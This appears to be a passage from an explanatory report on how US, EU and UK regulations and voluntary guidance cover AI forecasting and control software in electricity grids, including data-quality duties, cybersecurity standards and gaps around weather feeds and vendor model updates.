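NERC's reliability standards are mandatory, and in the United States a violation can bring a penalty of more than $1 million a day. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a 2024 submission to the US Department of Energy, reports over 100 standards and over 1,800 organizations registered to follow them. The standards cover the transmission grid and the power plants that keep it reliable. Federal law excludes local distribution from them, so the software that switches neighbourhood lines is mostly a matter for state regulators.

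NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (TOP-010) requires each transmission operator and balancing authority to have a procedure that includes criteria for judging the quality of real-time data, a way to show that quality to control-room staff, and steps to take when bad data affects its analysis. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (IRO-018) puts the same duty on reliability coordinators. In 2016 FERC ordered NERC to raise the risk rating of that duty from medium to high.

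NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives examples of data that operators might flag: readings outside a set range, readings that haven't updated in time, values entered by hand, and anything else marked as suspect. An operator can respond by contacting whoever supplies the data, switching to another source or entering a value manually.

These criteria detect ordinary faults, but they would miss the matching false readings from the three meters in the state estimation example. TOP-010 doesn't specifically require operators to look for false readings that match. An operator can comply while using false data, because auditors check for a suitable procedure and evidence that staff followed it.

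Both standards also address problems seen in the August 2003 blackout. Operators must have a monitor that warns staff when the alarm software fails, a warning FirstEnergy's control room did not get. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators must have criteria for judging the quality of their analysis, including state estimation. NERC's examples are whether the calculation reaches a solution and how far its results differ from the readings.

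TOP-010 requires balancing authorities to check the data that goes into their analysis, but it sets no equivalent requirement for the results.

The rules on keeping records could also hamper an investigation. Operators must keep most evidence of compliance for the current calendar year and the one before, but can discard logs and voice recordings after 90 days. If someone had been lowering archived demand readings for six months, the logs from the first three months might already be gone.

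### Does a weather feed or a forecast count as real-time data?

TOP-010 doesn't cover day-ahead forecasts, because "real-time" in NERC's standards means the present. Another standard, TOP-002, requires each balancing authority to have a plan for the next day that covers expected demand, the plants it will commit and its reserve. A newer version adds a process for extreme cold, which includes an hourly forecast for five days. TOP-002 doesn't limit the forecast's error or require a test with false temperatures.

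Live temperature readings that feed a five-minute forecast are harder to classify. TOP-010 covers the real-time data that a balancing authority needs for its analysis, and the balancing authority decides what that includes. NERC's *Operational Reliability Data*, an earlier version of TOP-003, requires the authority to keep a documented specification of the data it needs. The data-quality procedure has to cover live temperatures only if that specification includes them.

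A balancing authority can use the specification to require data from organizations that NERC regulates, such as the owners of power lines and power plants, but not from others, like commercial weather services.

### NERC's cyber security standards

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards mainly cover computer systems whose failure or misuse would, within 15 minutes, affect equipment that the transmission grid needs to run reliably. Dispatch software in a large control centre meets this test. A day-ahead forecasting model usually doesn't, because hours pass before a wrong forecast affects any equipment, but a five-minute forecast that goes straight into dispatch might.

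According to Mondaq, the standards that apply when AI interacts with control systems include CIP-005 (the electronic boundary around those systems), CIP-007 (security management) and CIP-010 (configuration changes). CIP-013 requires a plan for security risks from suppliers, and CIP-012 requires protection for real-time data sent between control centres.

These standards protect computers and connections, but not the accuracy of the data in a weather feed. A utility could approve the connection to its weather service, monitor it properly and still receive a forecast of 27 °C for a day that will reach 33 °C. CIP-012 wouldn't help, because a weather service isn't a control centre.

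The standards also leave a gap for model updates. CIP-010 requires utilities to keep a baseline record of each system, including its operating system, installed software and security patches, and to authorize changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), a blog post by Keirsten Brager for the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor's model update can change how a tool behaves without altering this baseline. The utility's change process might then miss the update completely. This is most likely with a cloud service, because the model runs on the vendor's computers and the utility sees only its output.

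The table shows how the two groups of standards would usually apply.

| Data or software | Data-quality duty (TOP-010) | CIP standards |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry from the transmission grid | Yes | Yes, for the control-centre systems that use it |
| Live temperatures for a five-minute forecast | If the balancing authority lists them | The connection, if it enters a protected system |
| Day-ahead weather forecast | No | Usually no |
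| Day-ahead demand forecast from a cloud service | No | Usually no |
| Automatic switching on local lines | No | Usually no |

### What regulators have done about AI

The main federal actions on AI and electricity in 2026 concerned data centres and energy trading. On 16 July, FERC ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards by the end of the year for "computational loads", such as AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said these customers can change their demand almost instantly, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November. The order covers AI as a user of electricity, so it doesn't apply to a utility's own forecasting model.

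On 19 November FERC's enforcement office issued its first compliance guidance on AI in energy trading. The recommended practices include testing AI trading strategies on past data and auditing them, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). FERC's staff also warned that a company can't defend itself against a charge of market manipulation by blaming its AI.

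FERC would probably take a similar view of a reliability violation that began with an AI forecast. Mondaq still describes it as an open question whether an AI-driven decision would carry the same risk of penalties as a human one. But the standards make no exception for software, and penalties already depend partly on whether a company had a compliance program and reported the violation itself.

States have mostly asked questions so far. According to Mondaq, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance by August 2026 on how utilities use AI in their operations. New York's order in September required an inventory but set no technical tests.

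### When is grid software high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates high-risk systems more strictly than any others it permits. Annex III of the Act lists AI intended as a "safety component" in the supply of electricity as high-risk. Mondaq advises power generators with European operations to check whether their systems qualify.

The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A recital, part of the introduction that helps courts interpret the law, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres and systems that monitor water pressure.

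A day-ahead demand forecast doesn't fit that description well. Operators need it for normal operation, and it protects nobody directly. The best argument for including it rests on the second half of the definition, since a forecast that is far too low could lead to load shedding and endanger someone who uses medical equipment at home. But reserve, later forecasts and operators' decisions come between the forecast and the outage. An ordinary demand forecast therefore probably isn't a safety component. The duties are not yet in force, so no court has had reason to decide the question.

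A learned model that disconnects customers to stop a line from overheating would be much more likely to qualify, because its purpose is protection. A learned voltage controller is hard to classify. Its failure could damage equipment, which fits the definition, but it doesn't fit the recital because a network needs voltage control to function.

The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare information for a later assessment. A company that relies on this exemption must document its reasons.

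### What Article 15 asks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which developers can achieve with backup systems or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, the developer must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future training.

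The article also deals with attacks. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial inputs.

Article 15 sets no numerical limits, so the developer of a learned voltage controller couldn't tell from it whether twice the usual number of voltage violations during an attack would be acceptable. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, and delays in writing them were a main reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

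The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, including those in critical infrastructure. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery. Once the duties apply, violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

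### The EU's electricity network code on cybersecurity

A separate EU regulation, the network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows, has been in force since June 2024, and its requirements apply in stages. It may cover more forecasting systems than the AI Act because its coverage depends on how much an attack would disturb the grid, whether or not the software uses AI.

National authorities identify organizations whose compromise could have a high or critical impact on cross-border electricity flows. Those organizations must assess their risks and protect the systems behind their most important processes, including against risks from suppliers. They must also report a serious cyberattack within four hours of recognizing that it is reportable.

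The code can also apply to outside companies that provide critical IT services. A cloud company that forecasts demand for a national grid could be covered if an attack on the service would have a large enough effect, while a service for one small town almost certainly would not be. The code is about cyberattacks, so it offers little protection against a stuck thermometer or a model trained without data from extreme cold.

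### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to the information systems their services rely on. In electricity, the regulations cover the transmission system, as well as local network operators that could disrupt supply to more than 250,000 customers.

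That duty has no 15-minute test, so it could cover a day-ahead forecast more easily than NERC's CIP standards could. It is also less specific, so an operator and its regulator could disagree about whether "appropriate" measures include a second weather service. The energy regulator Ofgem published guidance on AI in May 2025 that explains how existing duties apply and doesn't create new ones.

### Government and industry guidance

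The most detailed official advice on AI in control systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which is explicitly voluntary. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The advice comes from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its Australian counterpart.

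The agencies recommend several of the safeguards described earlier. They advise operators to protect training data from deliberate and accidental poisoning, record a model's inputs and outputs, and set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. Operators should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones, a measure on which several attack detectors did poorly. Staff should learn to check AI output against other sensors.

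The agencies recommend limiting AI's ability to operate equipment without a person involved, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also prefer designs in which a control network sends data out to the AI system, so that the AI system has no permanent access to the network. For a cloud forecast, this would protect the control room from the cloud company, but the forecast still has to be sent back to the control room, and it could be false.

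CISA and its partners refer operators to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is also voluntary and covers every industry. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For a demand forecast, a utility would decide who is responsible for the model, list the decisions that depend on it, test how far false temperatures shift the forecast, and choose a response, such as holding more reserve. The framework doesn't specify how many megawatts of forecast error are acceptable.

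The power industry is trying to fill in some of that detail. EPRI has started a project called SAFERai.power to produce a list of AI failure modes, templates for documenting risk and an open-source assessment toolkit. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC, PJM, MISO and TVA among more than 25 founding members. Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell AI products, are also members. Both the technology provider and the utility would supply evidence for the templates, which could help a utility that can't inspect a vendor's model.

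### A cloud forecast fed by a commercial weather service

Suppose a US balancing authority buys its day-ahead demand forecast from a cloud company, which gets its temperatures from a commercial weather service. A fault at the weather service makes every temperature it forecasts for the next day 6 degrees too low. If demand rises by 240 MW per degree, as in the earlier 24-input model, the demand forecast will be 1,440 MW too low.

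The balancing authority could follow all the standards described above and still miss the error. Its telemetry is accurate, so its TOP-010 procedure finds nothing wrong. Nobody has attacked its control centre. Its plan for the next day includes expected demand, as TOP-002 requires, but the figure is wrong.

The table shows who would have to make each check under NERC's standards, and what the balancing authority could add by contract.

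| What needs checking | Duty under NERC's standards | What a contract could add |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own telemetry | Balancing authority | What the cloud company does when readings are missing |
| Temperature forecasts | None | A second weather source and prompt notice of faults |
| Changes to the forecasting model | None, unless the model is part of a CIP system | Advance notice and time to test the new version |
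| Security of the cloud company | Balancing authority's supplier plan, if the service is part of a CIP system | Audits and notice of security incidents |
| The plan for the next day | Balancing authority | A backup forecast that doesn't use the same weather data |
| Records of what went wrong | Balancing authority, for its own compliance | Copies of the inputs behind every forecast |

CISA and its partners suggest similar contract terms. They advise buyers to ask where a model runs, how the vendor uses the buyer's data and whether the buyer can switch off AI features. They also want vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, which would include evidence that a forecasting model fails in extreme cold.

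CIP-013 gives the buyer only limited help, even when it applies. It requires a plan for managing supplier risk but does not cover the terms of a contract or the vendor's compliance with them. A small utility may also lack the bargaining power to change a large cloud company's standard terms.

Compensation may be small compared with the damage. Suppose the service costs $200,000 a year and the contract limits the cloud company's liability to that amount. In the earlier 10,000 MW example, one hour of shortage cost customers $5.24 million, about 26 times the limit. The balancing authority can't rely on compensation to cover a serious failure, so it has more reason to pay for a second forecast.

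In the EU, these duties would depend on whether the forecast was high-risk under the AI Act. If it was, the cloud company would have to meet Article 15, while the utility would have to monitor the system and check any input data it controlled. That wouldn't include the weather data if the cloud company had chosen the supplier. The Act would also require a written agreement between the cloud company and suppliers whose services form part of the system. If the forecast wasn't high-risk, none of these duties would apply, and the utility would depend on the contract and any duties under cybersecurity law.

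### Does the power sector need rules specifically for AI?

One argument for new rules is that existing sector regulations typically apply to the owners and operators of infrastructure but not to their equipment suppliers, as *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group at the International Society of Automation, notes. The briefing also argues that companies hesitate to invest because they lack regulatory guidance. CISA and its partners note that most international technical standards for AI suit office computing better than industrial control.

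The working group included several large equipment makers and a NERC employee, though the briefing isn't an official position of the society. The briefing proposes a "bright line" that would ban generative AI, such as language models, from controlling critical systems unless a person makes the final decision. Other machine learning could be acceptable because it can be deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output.

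That rule would address unpredictable software but do little about corrupted data. A deterministic forecasting model that receives a temperature 6 degrees too low will make the same wrong forecast every time. Nearly all the successful attacks on forecasts described earlier were on models that the rule would allow. The briefing also recommends restricting AI that affects the work of balancing authorities and reliability coordinators, which could include demand forecasts if regulators interpret the recommendation broadly.

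People who think existing duties are enough can point to standards based on results. Under NERC's balancing standards, for example, a balancing authority's area control error may not stay outside a set limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. The limit is the same whether the demand forecast came from a neural network, a linear regression or an experienced dispatcher. The operator can therefore choose the cheapest protection, such as more reserve, and a regulator doesn't have to keep up with each new type of model.

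Rules that cover only AI could also miss the same problem in older software. In Luo and colleagues' tests, linear regression and neural networks both failed under heavy tampering, and any method that learns from past data can forecast poorly in unfamiliar weather. Such rules might also lead a utility to keep a worse statistical model to avoid the paperwork required for a better AI model.

However, standards based on results protect the grid more than they protect customers. If a false forecast leaves an operator 1,000 MW short, the operator can disconnect 1,000 MW of customers in time to keep its area control error within the limit. This is the right decision and complies with the balancing standard, but the customers still lose power. Penalties also come after the event, and serious shortages are too rare to show which operators have fragile forecasts.

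The largest gap in NERC's standards concerns the data used in day-ahead forecasts. NERC could close it without defining AI by extending the data-quality duty in TOP-010 to weather feeds and purchased forecasts, and by requiring operators to record how much a plausible temperature error would change the forecast. These requirements would apply to both regression models and neural networks. The case for AI-specific rules is stronger for vendors' unannounced model updates and for testing with adversarial inputs, because the current standards don't require a utility to address either when the model runs outside a CIP system.
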